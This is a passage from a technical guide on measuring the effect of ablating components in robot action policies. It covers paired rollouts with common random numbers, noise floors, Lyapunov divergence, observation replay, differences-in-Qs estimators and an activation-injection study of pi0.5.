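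The change made by a fixed intervention still depends partly on the state. Multiplying a feature by 0.5, for example, makes a larger change when the feature is more active. But the factor stays the same, so the experimenter can describe the altered network completely before the rollout starts. This makes a fixed factor or a fixed replacement the better choice for studying a component's role, while a controller suits testing whether steering can improve the robot.

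### Defaults for a first experiment

A reasonable first experiment is to delete the component in windows of equal length at three or four events, such as the approach, the grasp and the release. In a task of 100 to 200 steps, each window could last 10 to 30 steps. A full-rollout deletion can be run alongside these, but if it reduces success to zero, it won't show in which phases the policy needs the component.

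Next, the experimenter varies the strength in the window with the largest effect. Factors of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.5 give a rough curve, and more values are useful where success changes abruptly. A continuous measure, such as lift height or completion time, should accompany the success rate. If nothing changes at any strength, it is worth trying a longer window or removing several components together before dismissing the site.

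Every condition also needs a control that pushes the activations in a random direction by the same amount, at the same layer and during the same steps. Several random directions are better than one, because the policy will happen to be sensitive to some of them. Four windows, one full rollout and five strengths make ten conditions for the component and ten for the controls. At 20 rollouts each, that is 400 rollouts per component, which is practical in a simulator but rarely on a real robot.

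## Running paired rollouts and separating effect from noise

With 20 rollouts per condition, a fall in the success rate from 70% to 60% means two fewer successes. If the two sets of rollouts are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 15 percentage points, so chance alone often produces a 10-point gap. More rollouts would help, but pairing them takes less work. In *paired rollouts*, the intact and altered policies start from the same scene and use the same random numbers, so an easy start or a lucky draw affects both results.

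### Setting up a pair

Chance enters a rollout through the start state, the environment (sensor noise, for example) and the policy's own sampling of actions. In a simulator, a researcher can control all three:

1. Choose the start states before seeing any results, and save each one completely, including the simulator's internal variables and the policy's initial memory.
2. Assign each start state one random seed for the environment and one for the policy's sampling.
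3. Run the intact policy and every altered version from each start state with its seeds.
4. Subtract the intact result from the altered one for each start state, and analyse these differences.

Reusing a seed does not guarantee that paired runs use the same random numbers for the same events. An ordinary generator produces one long sequence, and each request takes the next number. Suppose the simulator requests an extra number to vary the friction whenever the gripper touches the bowl. If the intact arm touches the bowl at step 40 and the ablated arm misses it, the two runs use different numbers for everything that follows. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) describes this fault in epidemic models. In its example, the program draws an incubation time only if person 1 catches the disease. A vaccine that protects person 1 also removes that draw, so person 2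 receives a different random number and may fall ill for reasons unrelated to the vaccine. According to *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024), the outcomes of such simulations quickly lose their covariance after the first difference.

The remedy is to compute each random number from a label instead of its place in a sequence:

random number = g(seed, time step, purpose, index)

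Here g is a counter-based generator, a function that returns a random-looking number but always the same one for the same inputs. The camera noise at step 41 is therefore the same in both runs, whatever happened at step 40. The label must include the time step, or the same number would recur at every step.

Buffalo and colleagues stress that choosing a label is a modelling decision, since the label defines which events count as the same in both runs. If an ablation delays the arm by ten steps, the random number for step 60 may affect the lift in one run and the grasp in the other. A researcher could instead count steps from the first contact with the bowl, but an ablated arm may never make contact. The time step is usually the safer label because every run that lasts long enough has a step 60.

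Misaligned random numbers waste the benefit of pairing, but they do not bias the average difference, because each run is still a valid random run of its own policy. A placebo test can reveal misalignment. The researcher adds code to one run that requests a random number and discards it. If the rollout changes, the numbers are not aligned. An unchanged rollout suggests that they are aligned but does not prove it.

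Researchers can't replay the environment's noise on a real robot, but they can mark the bowl's start positions on the table. They can also alternate runs of the intact and altered policies, so that a warming motor or changing daylight affects both about equally.

### Sharing randomness between discrete choices

π0.5 turns a random vector into a sequence of movements, so both runs only need the same vector whenever they plan. Sharing randomness is less straightforward for a policy that picks from a list of options, because the two versions assign different probabilities to them. The *Gumbel-max construction* handles this case. For each option j, the program draws a number uⱼ between 0 and 1 and computes

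gⱼ = −log(−log uⱼ)

It then picks the option with the largest value of log pⱼ + gⱼ, where pⱼ is the policy's probability for that option. This rule selects option j with probability exactly pⱼ. To couple two policies, the researcher gives both the same gⱼ and lets each use its own pⱼ.

Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, point out that PyTorch's default sampler already works this way. When they compared language models on standard tests, coupling let them reach the same conclusions with up to 75% fewer samples. They also prove that, for single-token answers, coupling reduces the variance if the two models are similar enough. A policy and a mildly ablated copy of it are likely to be similar enough, at least until their inputs diverge.

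Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, use an example with four options to show why the choice of sampler matters:

| Option | Probability before the change | Probability after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0% |
| 2 | 25% | 25% |
| 3 | 30% | 25% |
| 4 | 20% | 50% |

Suppose that option 2 came up before the change, and we want to know what would have come up after it. A simple sampler could lay the options end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and pick the one at a random point. Option 2 covers the stretch from 0.25 to 0.5 before the change and option 3 covers it afterwards, so the same random point would give option 3. If the programmer had listed option 4 before option 3, it would give option 4. Both orderings produce the right probabilities, so no data can show which answer is correct.

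Option 3 is an odd answer because its probability fell while option 2's stayed the same. Oberst and Sontag exclude such answers with a property they call *counterfactual stability*, which allows the outcome to switch from one option to another only if the other option's probability grew by a larger factor. The Gumbel-max construction has this property, so here it either keeps option 2 or switches to option 4. Over all draws, the choices before and after the change agree 60% of the time, compared with 24% for independent draws. The maximum possible agreement is 70%, which requires a *maximal coupling*, a method that *Scoring What Matters* (2026) applies to language models and their updated versions. A maximal coupling requires both sets of probabilities for each draw, whereas Gumbel-max runs can take place separately.

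Reading a pair as a counterfactual, such as "this rollout succeeded, and without the component it would have failed", assumes that the sampler reproduces the way chance actually works. Oberst and Sontag show that this assumption cannot be tested with data. In a simulator the statement is true of the program as written, but another sampler with the same probabilities could make a different rollout fail. The choice of sampler can change how many pairs have different outcomes without changing the average effect. For example, with success rates of 70% and 60%, anywhere from 10% to 70% of pairs could change outcome.

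### How many rollouts pairing saves

Let Y be the result of an intact rollout and Y′ that of its altered partner, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. The difference is D = Y′ − Y. Its variance is the average of

[(Y′ − average of Y′) − (Y − average of Y)]²

Expanding the square gives the two variances, v₁ and v₂, minus twice the covariance:

Var(D) = v₁ + v₂ − 2cov

The two policies' outcomes have positive covariance in paired rollouts if the same start states and random numbers tend to help or harm both policies, but zero covariance in independent rollouts.

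A yes-or-no result with probability p has variance p(1 − p), so success rates of 70% and 60% give variances of 0.21 and 0.24. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of rollouts per policy is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × Var(D) / difference²

Without pairing this is 7.85 × 0.45 / 0.01, or about 353 rollouts per policy and 706 in total.

Now suppose that, in paired rollouts, 14% of pairs turn from success to failure and 4% from failure to success. The difference is still 10 points. D² is 1 in 18% of pairs and 0 in the rest, so Var(D) = 0.18 − 0.1² = 0.17, which implies a covariance of 0.14. The standard test for such data, McNemar's test, compares the result with the variance that would apply if the changes in both directions were equally common, which is 0.18. The required number of pairs becomes

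n = (1.96 × √0.18 + 0.84 × √0.17)² / 0.1² ≈ 139

The experiment therefore needs 278 rollouts instead of 706. The saving depends on how many pairs change in both directions:

| Success to failure | Failure to success | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 76 |
| 14% | 4% | 139 |
| 24% | 14% | 296 |
| 28% | 18% | 359 |

The last row is what independent runs would produce.

Sharing only the start states reduces the requirement to about 261 pairs if half of the scenes are easy (95% success intact, 85% ablated) and half are hard (45% and 35%). Any further reduction has to come from the shared random numbers. These success rates aren't known beforehand, so it is sensible to estimate them with a pilot of a few dozen pairs.

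### The noise floor

Before attributing a changed outcome to an ablation, a researcher should run the unmodified policy twice with identical start states and seeds. Even so, the two runs often differ, because parallel hardware can add numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. The share of outcomes that differ between these runs is the *noise floor*.

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much repeated runs vary in language-model agents that fix software bugs. They ran twelve configurations ten times each on the same 500 tasks. Within a configuration, the best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the agents' texts often diverged within the first few percent of tokens. Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always picks the likeliest token, did not remove the variation, and it changed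 the agents' performance. The model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks with normal sampling and 20.4% at temperature zero in the same software, with a standard deviation of 1.0 point between runs in both cases. Switching off sampling can therefore change the policy being studied without removing the noise.

A second check is a sham intervention, in which the editing code runs but leaves the activations unchanged, for instance by multiplying a feature by 1. Such an edit can still alter the rounding and start a divergence that has nothing to do with the component. In weather research, Ancell (2017), in *The Effects of Numerical Noise on Perturbation Experiments*, similarly reports that changing one part of a widely used weather model creates tiny numerical errors that spread faster than any realistic physical effect. A difference far from the original change may therefore not have a physical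 cause.

Noise can change many individual outcomes while barely changing the average. *Simple Agentic Memory for Generalist Robot Policies* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared two behaviourally equivalent evaluations of a robot system over 2,400 episodes. The outcome differed in 11.9% of episodes, but the success rate changed by only 0.42 percentage points because the changes nearly cancelled. At this noise level, the standard error of a difference in success rates from noise alone is 1.2 points with 800 pairs and 4.9 points with 50. A drop of 8 points would therefore be convincing with 800 pairs but not with 50.

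An average close to zero can also hide real changes. In *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, Sawada and Kasahara (2026) exposed robot policies to six disturbances, such as a shifted camera or a reworded instruction, one at a time and then all together. They used the same 400 combinations of start state and disturbance settings throughout. At medium severity, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded under each disturbance alone but failed under the combination in 13.5% of cases. In another 13.75%, it failed under at least one disturbance alone but succeeded under the combination. The net difference was 0.25 percentage points, although the outcome changed in more than a quarter of cases. OpenVLA-OFT does not sample its actions, so random sampling of actions cannot explain these changes.

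For an ablation, the changes in each direction are therefore worth reporting as well as their difference, next to the same counts from the reruns. The counts are also more reproducible than the difference. When Sawada and Kasahara repeated the medium-severity test of π0.5 with a new seed, losses went from 20.25% to 18.5% and gains from 13.25% to 15.5%, but the net loss shrank from 7 points, with a confidence interval that just excluded zero, to 3 points.

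### When nearby runs separate

In some environments even a rounding error eventually changes the whole trajectory. The gap between two nearby runs grows, on average, as

gap after t steps ≈ e^(λt) × initial gap

where λ is the *maximal Lyapunov exponent*. If λ is negative, the runs converge. If it is positive, they separate until the gap is as wide as the range of motion allows. *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes 1/λ, the Lyapunov time, as the horizon beyond which predictions of the state become effectively meaningless.

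Young and Pugeault estimated these exponents for policies that control simulated bodies in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They made copies of the start state shifted by 0.0001, followed them for 1,000 steps and rescaled the gaps every ten steps to keep them small. For policies trained with SAC and TD3, two common algorithms, the exponents were negative in simple tasks such as balancing a pole and positive in walking and running. The exponents were zero when the body received no commands, so the policies caused the separation. In one walking task, changing the torso's angle by 0.0005 degrees led to clearly different movements after about 50 steps.

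In *GIFT* (2026), Young and Pugeault measured more policies and trained some of them further to follow a successful reference run. The table combines results from both studies. PPO and Dreamer V3 are other training algorithms. The maximum reward is 1,000.

| Policy and task | Exponent per step | Steps for tenfold growth | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer V3, two-legged walker | 0.161 | 14 | 949 |
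| SAC, two-legged walker | 0.066 | 35 | 976 |
| PPO, two-legged walker | 0.046 | 51 | 961 |
| SAC, humanoid walking | 0.192 | 12 | 920 |
| SAC with further training, humanoid walking | 0.003 | 677 | 940 |
| PPO, humanoid walking | 0.012 | 197 | 28 |

The two SAC policies for the humanoid earn similar rewards, but their exponents differ by a factor of more than 50, so a high reward is a poor guide to whether nearby runs stay together. A policy can also have a low exponent and perform badly, as PPO does on the humanoid, where it earns almost no reward. The further training did not always lower the exponent; PPO's rose from 0.046 to 0.053 on the two-legged walker.

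At an exponent of 0.192, a rounding error of 0.0000001 grows to 0.1 in about 72 steps, and an error ten times smaller takes only 12 steps longer. After that, two intact runs that differ only in rounding may be as far apart as an intact run and an ablated one, so the distance between their positions is little evidence of the ablation's effect. Early distances are still informative. Success counts over many pairs are too, because a robot can stay upright along many different paths. To find the period when distances are usable, a researcher can plot the distance from intact to ablated runs and from intact to sham runs at each step. Once the two curves meet, the distance no longer separates the ablation's effect from noise.

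Separation also weakens the pairing, because once two runs are far apart, the same random numbers no longer lead to similar results. Most of the remaining covariance then comes from the difficulty of the start state. In the walking task, Young and Pugeault found that tiny changes to the start could also greatly reduce the total reward of a policy that did well on average. One pair of rollouts is therefore weak evidence even if nothing in the simulator is random. Arms that handle objects may behave differently from walking bodies, but the same test works for them and needs only a few dozen rollouts.

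### Grouped episodes and many features

The *paired bootstrap* is a common way to calculate a confidence interval for paired data. The researcher draws pairs at random from the results, with replacement, until the new sample is as large as the original, then computes the average difference. The researcher repeats this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the averages as the interval. Drawing intact and altered results separately would lose the benefit of pairing.

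Episodes of the same task tend to react to an ablation in similar ways. If the differences within a task have a correlation of 0.1, 400 pairs from 40 tasks contain about as much information as 211 unrelated pairs. Resampling whole tasks instead of single pairs accounts for this correlation. Sawada and Kasahara drew 40 tasks with replacement, kept all ten cases of each, and repeated this 4,000 times. This is the right method for a claim about tasks of this kind in general, but resampling pairs within each task is enough for a claim about these 40 tasks alone.

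Testing many features also produces false findings. Among 1,000 features without any effect, about 50 will pass a test at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by 1,000, which keeps the chance of any false finding at 5% or less, but the earlier example then needs about 428 pairs per feature instead of 139. Ranking features by their response to events first, as Jin and colleagues do, shortens the list of features to test with paired rollouts.

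The feature with the largest measured effect also tends to look more important than it is. Suppose a researcher tests 100 useless features on 50 pairs each, and the two outcomes differ by chance in 18% of pairs. The standard error of each measured effect is 6 percentage points, so the most harmful-looking feature will appear to lower the success rate by about 15 points. Researchers can correct for this by selecting features on one set of start states and measuring their effects on another. Rerunning the old start states with new random seeds is not enough, because a feature may matter only in those scenes. If the claim extends to new tasks, the second set must contain tasks that were not used for selection.

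### A matched study of robot memory

Zhang and colleagues combine several of these precautions in a study of SimpleARM, a memory system they added to a robot policy based on π0.5. SimpleARM records facts that the current camera image may no longer show, such as which container hides a cube or how many swings the arm has completed. They removed parts of this software, but the same experimental design also works for removing activations inside a network.

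Each of ten ablations ran on 16 tasks with 50 episodes per task. All 800 episodes had an intact counterpart with the same task and episode number. Before looking at the outcomes, the experimenters used the program code and the activity in intact runs to predict which tasks each ablation would affect. The remaining tasks served as *negative controls*, where removal should make no difference. The table gives the changes in success rate for five of the ablations, in percentage points:

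| Removed part | Tasks predicted to need it | Change on those tasks | Change on the other tasks | Change overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated route | 2 | −68.0 | −3.4 | −11.5 |
| Progress count | 1 | −62.0 | −1.2 | −5.0 |
| Objects handled in a demonstration | 3 | −44.7 | −0.9 | −9.1 |
| Which container hides which cube | 2 | −53.0 | +0.9 | −5.9 |
| Tracking containers that move in a demonstration | 1 | −50.0 | +0.3 | −2.9 |

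The last row shows the value of the predictions. The overall loss of 2.9 points is about as large as the variation Zhang and colleagues attribute to noise, so they could easily have dismissed it. But nearly all of the loss occurs in the one task they had named in advance, where success fell by 50 points. Removing the route memory lowered success by 16 points in a task that never uses a route. They treat this drop as noise, which is reasonable for one group of 50 episodes among more than a hundred such comparisons.

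Removing the route memory turned 116 episodes from success to failure and 24 from failure to success. If the removal had no effect, the 140 changes should split about evenly, give or take 12, so chance is not a plausible explanation. For a claim about this benchmark, the standard error of the 11.5-point loss is about 1.4 points, treating the episodes as independent. For a prediction about new tasks, it is about 6 points, treating the 16 tasks as a sample from a larger population, because two of them account for most of the loss. Zhang and colleagues use 20,000 paired bootstrap samples for their intervals, but they ran each ablation with only one policy seed, so the intervals do not cover variation between seeds.

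Some of the negative controls are stricter because the removed part was active in them. In three counting tasks, SimpleARM recorded which container or object it was tracking in 44% to 77% of episodes but never used the record to choose an action. Removing the record changed success by +2.0 points, whereas someone ranking parts by how often they were active would have expected a loss. A network component has no program code to consult, but researchers can base their prediction on the task instead. For example, ablating a component that supposedly encodes the bowl's position should do little harm in tasks without a bowl.

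## Opening the loop to isolate the policy's own response

The difference between paired closed-loop rollouts mixes the effect of the ablation itself with the effect of the scenes it leads to. A researcher can separate the two by stopping the environment from responding at all, or by letting it respond to only one altered action.

### Replaying recorded observations

The simplest method is *observation replay*. The researcher records the camera images and joint readings from a rollout of the intact policy and gives them to the altered policy in the same order. The altered policy computes an action at every step, but the action is never executed, and the next input comes from the recording. If the two policies choose different actions at step 60, the bowl's position can't be the reason, because both received the same images. Replay measures the change in action on fixed states, and it works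 with recordings from real or simulated robots.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026) used recorded inputs to study π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, a VLA from Nvidia. The researchers sampled 10,000 steps from demonstrations of ten long LIBERO tasks and corrupted the instructions, for example by swapping "left" and "right" or deleting the text. They then measured how much each layer of the action-generating module contributed to the resulting error in predicting the demonstrated movement. Reversing directions or removing the instructions affected both models strongly, while more abstract wording had less effect. Wulff and Cangelosi note that this method shows whether and where language influences the action, but not whether the model interprets the instruction correctly.

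A large error on recorded steps also doesn't show how well the robot would perform the task. When Grant and colleagues ran π0.5 in closed loop on the same ten tasks, it still succeeded in 56.6% of rollouts without an instruction, compared with 86.4% with one.

A policy with memory must be run on the recording from the first step, and its memory may come to contradict the recorded images. If the altered policy stores that it just moved left but the recorded arm moved right, its next step combines a memory and an image that would never occur together in a real rollout. With a language-model agent, the researcher must choose whether the history lists the recorded actions or the ones the altered agent chose.

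### Closed-loop activity and replay in zebrafish

Neuroscientists have found that brain activity can differ between closed loop and replay even when the sensory input is identical. Buckley, Tajima and colleagues (2016), in *Brain State Control by Closed-Loop Environmental Feedback*, analysed recordings of paralysed zebrafish larvae in a virtual stream. Whenever a fish's motor nerves signalled swimming, a computer moved a striped pattern backwards, as if the fish were moving forwards. During replay, the fish saw the same motion again, but its swimming signals no longer affected it. On average, slow fluctuations in neural activity were weaker in the closed loop than during replay (p = 0.046), and neurons were less correlated with one another (p = 0.005).

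A simple model explains why. Let B be the activity, τ the time it takes to fade and w the strength of the feedback through the environment:

dB/dt = −B/τ + wB + noise

During replay, the term wB uses the recorded activity instead of the current activity. With negative feedback of wτ = −1, the variance of B in the closed loop is half its variance without input. During replay, it is 1.17 times the variance without input. In the closed loop, a random rise in activity produces input that pushes it back down. The replayed input counteracts fluctuations from the earlier run, so it only adds variation to the current run.

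Buckley and colleagues also used the replay data to predict how strongly feedback should suppress each neuron's fluctuations. Their predictions correlated with the observed suppression at 0.39. In *A theory of how active behavior stabilises neural activity*, Buckley and Toyoizumi (2018) conclude from the same fish data and a model of rodent whisking that open-loop methods alone cannot fully explain brain function. *Variability in locomotor dynamics reveals the critical role of feedback* (2020), a study of electric fish, argues that control circuits may not look well tuned to a task during playback, because feedback refines the behaviour when the loop is intact.

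Replay can change activity in this way in a recurrent policy that samples its actions, but not in an artificial policy without memory, which always produces the same activations from the same observation and random numbers. A researcher can check for the effect by replaying a recording made with the intact policy back to that policy. If the replay uses the original random numbers, the activations should match the recording apart from rounding. If it uses new ones, the researcher can compare the fluctuations in the activations with those in ordinary rollouts, as in the zebrafish study.

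### Both policies on both sets of states

Intact recordings contain only situations that the intact policy gets into. A two-by-two design adds states from ablated rollouts and tests both policies on both sets. Suppose that a researcher saves the simulator's state at step 60 of many intact and ablated rollouts, restarts each policy from all of them and obtains these success rates:

| Source of the states | Intact policy finishes the task | Ablated policy finishes the task |
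|---|---|---|
| Intact rollouts | 95% | 85% |
| Ablated rollouts | 70% | 20% |

The intact policy does 25 points worse from the ablated policy's states than from its own, so by step 60 the ablation has already led to states from which the intact policy can't always recover. From then on, the ablation lowers performance by 10 points when starting from the intact policy's states and by 50 points when starting from the ablated policy's states. *Let It Be Simple* restarts failed rollouts, which provides the lower row of such a table.

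Without a simulator, the researcher can replay recordings from the intact and ablated policies to both policies and compare their actions. If the actions differ by 2 mm on the intact policy's recordings and by 3 cm on the ablated policy's, the component matters mainly after something has gone wrong. Replaying only the intact policy's recordings would not reveal this.

Which states to sample depends on the question. Studying the grasp requires states from that phase in both sets. For the results to add up to the whole-rollout effect, each state has to appear as often as the ablated policy visits it, even if that means including many nearly identical images of a stalled arm.

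### Changing one action in a simulator

To measure the one-step effect, the researcher restarts the simulator twice from the same saved state with the same random numbers, so the runs differ only in which policy chooses the first action. The environment still responds, but the intervention directly changes only that action.

These effects are usually too small to detect at a single state. If a sustained ablation lowers the success rate by 20 points over 200 steps, one step accounts for 0.1 points on average. Detecting an effect that small takes about 16,000 pairs of rollouts, even if the outcome differs in only 0.2% of pairs. It is more efficient to use replay to find states where the original and ablated policies choose very different actions, and run the simulator only from those. For a policy that plans several actions at once, the altered step should be a whole plan.

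Another option is to run the ablated policy until a randomly chosen step, then copy the simulator. In one copy, the intact policy takes over immediately, and in the other it takes over after one more ablated step. By the performance difference lemma, the average difference in return between the copies, multiplied by the number of steps, equals the effect of ablating the policy for the whole rollout. Full rollouts measure that total with less compute, but grouping the random steps by phase shows where the loss arises.

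### Using a learned value function

Some training methods produce a network that estimates the value function. If it estimates Q, the researcher can subtract the estimate for the intact policy's action from the estimate for the altered policy's action. This estimates the one-step effect without further rollouts, so it is practical for thousands of recorded states.

The estimates are least reliable in states that were rare in the network's training data, which may be where the ablation does the most harm. In the two-state example, 80% of the ablated policy's loss arises off track, where the intact policy never goes. A network trained on intact rollouts still outputs estimates for those states, but no data support them. The same problem arises in states the training data covers if the altered policy chooses an action that the intact policy never tried there.

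When the value network shares layers with the policy, the researcher has to compute the values from intact activations, or the ablation will alter the value estimates as well as the action. In either case, it is worth comparing the estimates with simulated continuations from a few dozen states, half of them from ablated rollouts.

### Random ablation and differences in Qs

Leaving a component ablated for a whole rollout may be too risky on a real robot. A researcher can instead decide by coin flip at every step whether to ablate it. An ablation at one step can lower rewards long afterwards, and simply comparing the average reward at ablated and intact steps misses this carry-over.

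Farias, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Markovian Interference in Experiments*, studied this problem in online marketplaces. If a new feature persuades one customer to rent the last available home, the next customer can't rent it. Their *differences-in-Qs* estimator compares expected returns instead of immediate rewards:

estimate = average over visited states of [Q½(s, ablated) − Q½(s, intact)]

Here Q½(s, ablated) is the expected return after an ablated step in state s if the coin flips continue. For tasks without an end, it sums each step's reward minus the long-run average, so it stays finite.

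The accuracy of both estimates depends on d, the most that ablating one step can change the probabilities of the next state. The error of the simple comparison can be proportional to d, as can the effect itself. The error of differences in Qs is at most proportional to d². In the two-state example, d is 0.8 and the true loss per step is 0.333. The simple comparison gives 0.154, and differences in Qs give 0.237. If the ablated policy recovered with probability 0.7 instead of 0.2, d would be 0.3 and the true loss would be 0.125. The simple comparison would then give 0.111, and differences in Qs would give 0.123.

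*Estimation of Treatment Effects Under Nonstationarity via the Truncated Policy Gradient Estimator* (Johari, Peng and Xing, 2025) interprets the estimate as a slope, the rate at which the reward changes as the probability of treatment moves away from one half. In the two-state example, the loss rises more steeply as the share of ablated steps grows, so extending the slope at one half over the whole range underestimates the total.

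Reweighting the states removes the error. Off-track states make up 7.7% of the coin-flip data, but the correct weight is 16.7%, the average of their shares under permanent ablation and no ablation. With this weight, the estimate is exactly 0.333. In practice, the researcher has to estimate the weights, which is difficult for states that are rare in the data.

Farias and colleagues prove a lower bound on the variance of any unbiased estimator, and this bound is higher when the ablated policy often visits states that are rare in the data. Suppose that a permanently ablated policy would spend 10% of its time in a state that makes up 0.1% of the data. That state then contributes 100 times as much to the bound as it would if it made up 10% of the data. Differences in Qs omits the weights, which introduces some bias but lowers the variance. In some systems, it lowers the variance by a factor that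 grows exponentially with the number of states.

They also tested the method in a simulation of ride-hailing in Manhattan, on three changes to how the system assigns drivers. The true effects were +0.5%, −0.9% and −4.6%, and only differences in Qs got the sign right in all three cases. The value function was a rough approximation based on the number of drivers with each number of passengers, which introduced a bias that the theory does not cover.

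*Correcting for Interference in Experiments* (Farias, Li et al., 2023) gives a version for tasks that end, which needs neither the state nor a learned value function. For each step, the researcher adds up the rewards from that step to the end. The researcher then subtracts the total of these sums over intact steps from the total over ablated steps, and doubles the result to get the estimate. If the only reward is 1 for success, a successful rollout contributes 2 × (number of ablated steps − number of intact steps) and a failed one contributes zero.

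This method is very noisy when there are many coin flips. With 200 flips and a success rate of 70%, a standard error of 5 percentage points requires about 67,000 rollouts, even after subtracting the average success rate from each result. Paired rollouts reach the same precision with about 70 pairs if 14% of pairs change from success to failure and 4% from failure to success. Flipping the coin only once in each of four phases reduces the 67,000 rollouts to about 1,300 but increases d. The method therefore makes sense mainly where full ablated rollouts are impossible.

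A learned value function can reduce the noise. Farias and colleagues start from its prediction and correct it with the difference between the observed and predicted returns. The correction introduces no bias, even if the prediction is poor, as long as the researcher knows the coin-flip probabilities. In simulations of the video platform Douyin, this method cut the variance by 95%. The correction still relies on the states in the data, so it doesn't solve the problem of missing states.

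Johari and colleagues instead count rewards over only the next k steps, which lowers the variance but ignores later effects. In the two-state example, summing over three steps gives 0.227, close to the 0.237 from the full sum. A short sum is of little use if the only reward comes at the end, so a robot experiment would need a measure recorded throughout the task, such as the distance to the target.

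### Injecting one task's activations into another

Activation injection opens the loop inside the network instead. Grant and colleagues used it to test whether a VLA moves toward an object or toward the place where the object stood during training. They gave π0.5 scene B and the instruction for task B, but replaced the activations in the last two of its action expert's 18 layers with activations from task A, at every step and for all 50 planned actions. The success rate on task B fell to 2.6%.

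To classify the movements, they compared the direction of each action with the directions in ordinary rollouts of A and B. Their main figures leave out near-ties, where the two cosine similarities differ by at most 0.05:

| Model | Closer to task A, near-ties left out | Closer to task A, near-ties included |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.4% | 77.9% |
| X-VLA | 99.8% | 52.8% |
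| GR00T N1.5 | 57.0% | 6.7% |
| SmolVLA | 52.1% | 52.1% |

The π0.5 result, from 1,968 episodes, doesn't depend on near-ties, which make up only 0.3% of its steps. Near-ties matter a great deal for X-VLA, whose second figure uses the gripper's velocity and would be even lower, at 39.5%, with actions. GR00T's second figure also uses velocity, and only 5.6% of its steps are near-ties, so most of the fall from 57.0% to 6.7% must come from the change of measure. SmolVLA's two figures are the same because its classifier has no near-tie rule.

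SmolVLA's 52.1% is the average of 78.6% for injection into the action expert and 25.6% for injection into the vision-language part. Grant and colleagues attribute SmolVLA's resistance to the way it interleaves the two parts. But in SmolVLA they replaced only what each layer's feed-forward block adds to the activations, which is a weaker intervention than the one in π0.5, so the comparison isn't enough to determine how much of the difference comes from the architecture.

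They repeated the experiment on a real UR10e arm, with a version of π0.5 trained on seven tabletop tasks. When they injected the activations for stacking blocks while the instruction named a soft toy, the arm reached for the blocks in 26 of 26 trials. When they injected the soft-toy activations while the instruction was to stack blocks, it performed the soft-toy task in 18 of 26. In the other eight, it also reached for the toy but failed to grasp it. Without injection, the arm performed the other task in none of 49 trials. When they injected random directions of the same size, it did so in one of 48.

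Finally, they moved the object 10 to 15 cm from its recorded position. In all 50 trials, the arm went to the old position and grasped and released empty air or whatever block was there. They conclude that VLAs learn "coordinate-bound motor programs", movements tied to fixed positions in the workspace rather than to visible objects.

### What the injected policy could still see

Much of this result follows from the choice of layers. Only the output stage, which turns the activations into a movement, comes after layer 17, so overwriting both layers for all planned actions stops scene B from influencing the command. π0.5 also uses random noise to generate its actions. When Grant and colleagues reused the recorded noise on the real arm, the network's output matched the recorded action exactly. They did not reuse it in the main simulations, where the noise adds an error to each command.

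A policy that tracked objects perfectly would produce the same result. Suppose such a policy sees a bowl on the left during task A, so its last layers encode a leftward movement. If a researcher writes those activations back during task B, the arm moves left whether or not a bowl is there. The 99.6% result therefore shows that the last layers determine the command, but it doesn't show how the policy chooses its target when it can see.

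For the same reason, the 50 displaced-object trials can't settle the question, because recorded commands lead to the recorded place wherever the object is. Without injection, the policy reached the displaced object when given the source task's instruction, which suggests that it uses the object's visible position. Grant and colleagues therefore attribute the fixed coordinates to the injected program. When they cut the fine-tuning data to a tenth, all 54 injected episodes still matched task A, but replayed commands would give this result with any amount of data.

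The random-direction controls address a different objection, that any large disturbance might push the policy into a familiar movement. In 200 simulated episodes with random directions, the movement was closer to task A in 45.5%, about the rate expected by chance. The specific content of the activations therefore matters. But random activations contain no recorded commands, so this result is also compatible with simple playback.

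A high score on this measure doesn't require a coherent movement towards the recorded object. When the recorded steps were shuffled in one test, 87.0% of episodes still counted as task A, compared with 100% in the original order and none without injection. In models trained on different amounts of data, the shuffled figure was 70% to 83%. Comparing whole paths is a stricter test. By that comparison, π0.5 was closer to task A in 90.7% of episodes on one LIBERO suite, 86.4% on another and 45.8% on the suite with the longest tasks. Grant and colleagues attribute the 45.8% figure to differences in rollout length.

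Mixing recorded and live activations leaves scene B some influence. With 25% recorded activations, 4 of 35 episodes counted as task A, and with 50%, 34 of 35 did. This makes the comparison fairer, but the activations were mixed at two successive layers. At 50%, layer 17 already received a half-recorded signal from layer 16, so the final mixture was probably closer to three quarters recorded than half. The result also doesn't show whether the live part encoded an object or a coordinate.

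Some evidence that the policy moves to fixed positions comes from tests in which it could see. Grant and colleagues cite a benchmark in which moving the objects lowered π0.5's success rate from 92–98% to 8–38%. This shows that the policy depends on object positions, but the arm could have failed without going to the old positions. On the real arm, after the injected recording ended, the policy performed fragments of its trained tasks at their trained positions.

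Another of their experiments comes closer to the needed test. They replaced the instruction with meaningless filler and added a single direction to the activations at the instruction's positions, early in the vision-language part. The policy completed the chosen task in 113 of 150 episodes, compared with 6 of 150 for a random direction. The images and the action expert remained live, so the policy itself had to find the object. But the objects were in the same places as in the recording, so aiming for the object and aiming for the place produced the same movement. Repeating this edit with the objects moved would separate the two explanations, provided the researcher also ran the policy with its normal instruction in the same scenes.

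## Explaining an ablation that appears to do nothing

Suppose a researcher ablates a component of the bowl-placing policy for whole rollouts, and the success rate stays at 90%. The component may have no role in the task. Alternatively, another component in the network may have taken over its role, or the policy may have corrected the resulting errors at later steps. The rollouts may also not have included a situation that requires the component. Or the ablation may have changed how the arm moves without changing the success rate.

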